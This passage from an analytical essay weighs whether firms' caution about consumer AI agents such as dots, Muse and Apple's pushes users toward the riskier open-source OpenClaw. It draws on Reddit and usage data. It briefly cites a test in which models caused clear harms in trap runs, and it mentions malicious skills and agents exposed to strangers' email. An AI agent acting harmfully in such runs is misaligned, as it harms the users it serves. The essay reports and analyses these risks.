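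Accenture found that one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval, according to *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026), which suggests that a small group wants real autonomy. These people are the most likely to find a large firm's confirmation steps annoying and look for a less restricted agent. Most of them still will not install OpenClaw, because setting up an agent takes much more effort than saying in a survey that they trust one.

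The best evidence about people who did install it comes from Reddit. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 first-person posts from the end of January to late April 2026, using a language model to label them. The labels recorded which value was at stake in each post, such as affordability or control, and whether the user's experience satisfied it. The concerns clustered around the conditions people set before the agent started work, including what it could access, when it had to ask and how much it cost.

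Of the posts about what the agent achieved, 67.7% described the value at stake as satisfied, compared with only 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. People who write about a risk are usually worried about it or complaining, so the remaining 89.3% is not an estimate of how many users were harmed. Reddit also attracts enthusiasts, who may take more care than average or give their agents more power. The study shows that many users thought about access, but it does not give the share who connected a mailbox or a payment card.

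Many early users bought separate Mac minis. These lower k because a malicious skill running on one cannot search the owner's main computer, but they do not protect a connected mailbox.

### Why caution can still protect people

Most people use what comes with their phone or with an app they already have. If 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users connected a mailbox to an agent, that would be about 10 million people, more than 30 times the 300,000 assumed for OpenClaw. A large firm's choice of default setting can therefore affect far more people than an open-source project reaches at its peak.

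The effort and cost of using OpenClaw also limited displacement. Of the 18 parts of the agent that Ma and colleagues examined through posts, resource accounting (how use is measured and charged) had the lowest satisfaction, at 35.3%. The Information reports that the start-up Genspark offered a safer version on a virtual computer in the cloud for $80 or $140 a month. People only mildly curious about agents had good reason to wait for a free one from a company they knew.

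Caution also works better when a firm restricts particular actions than when it withholds the whole product. If a firm releases an agent that must ask before every purchase, it lowers h, and few users will leave for OpenClaw over one extra tap. If it releases nothing, everyone who wants an agent has a reason to look elsewhere. The limits dots has on purchases and password changes are therefore more likely to reduce harm overall than Apple's lack of a comparable agent.

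This advantage could shrink as substitutes become easier to install, as OpenClaw did with version 2.0. Less experienced users would then adopt them, increasing both the number of people who turn to substitutes and the average harm per user.

### Why one firm's caution may change little

A cautious company cannot keep people away from its rivals' agents. In March 2026, Axios described a race among Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others to release agents that businesses would find more acceptable than OpenClaw. Several promoted theirs as more secure. Competition among consumer agents was just as strong by the autumn, and the firms keep adding features. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus* that OpenAI will soon give dots their own email addresses. This will make them more useful for arranging meetings, but it could also expose the model to more text from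 strangers.

Apple is under the same pressure to catch up, according to MobileSyrup's *Apple pushing to get more agentic Siri ASAP* (2026). An iPhone owner who wants an agent can install Muse today, so OpenClaw is no longer the main substitute for a missing Apple agent.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival's free agent app is only one and a half times as risky as the agent Apple would have released. The threshold rises to 67%, so Apple's caution would add harm only if more than two-thirds of the people denied its agent used the rival's, which is unlikely. But many more people will install a free app than will set up OpenClaw. If half of the 100 million people denied an Apple agent used the rival's, withholding would avoid 25,000 incidents a year, compared with 100,000 if nobody switched. Withholding would protect the people who waited, but all 100 million would go without Apple's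 agent.

The effects of a delay can also outlast it. Gurman warned that after a year with a rival's agent, people would find it "hard to undo that relationship", because the agent would have learned their habits and stored their information. If Apple eventually releases a safer agent, some of those people may no longer want to switch. Someone who chooses a riskier product in 2026 because of the delay may still be using it in 2028, which annual calculations don't count.

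Restrictions by model suppliers have not stopped people from using OpenClaw either. OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models, ranked it among the ten most active apps in early December. The nine models used most with OpenClaw there came from StepFun, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Nvidia, and an OpenAI model was tenth, with about 1.5% of the top ten's tokens. OpenRouter's data leaves out people who connect directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, so its ranking probably exaggerates the share of cheaper models. Still, someone who loses access to Claude has plenty of alternatives.

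All five of these companies have published open-weight models, which anyone can download. If one supplier stops serving OpenClaw users, another can host the same model. Running a model at home is harder. The Irish Times notes that Meta's downloadable Muse Glimmer needs 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, more than its columnist's laptop could provide. Most people who depend on open-weight models still need a company to run them.

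Pushing users towards a cheaper model could make their agents more dangerous. Olieslagers and colleagues tested three models with only a one-sentence instruction and checked every violation by hand. They found clear harms in 34 of 175 trap runs with Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash, OpenClaw's fifth most-used model on OpenRouter, and in 15 of 174 with Claude Opus 5.5. They ran this comparison outside OpenClaw, but the difference is large enough to matter. A supplier that makes its safest model too expensive for OpenClaw users may increase k without reducing the number of people at risk.

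### A comparison that could measure displacement

Comparing Europe with the United States could show how many people switch to OpenClaw when large firms withhold their agents. For most of 2026, European consumers could not get Spark, Muse or dots, while Americans gained access to all three between May and September. If a lack of alternatives drives people to OpenClaw, its use should have fallen more slowly in Europe than in the United States after those launches. That difference should have begun to shrink once OpenAI opened dots to Europeans in December.

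OpenRouter could compare the number of accounts using OpenClaw across regions, and security firms could do the same with the installations they find online. Researchers would need to allow for differences in price, advertising and the number of programmers. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and no survey of consumers' trust in agents is known to have asked what people did when a company withheld an agent they wanted.
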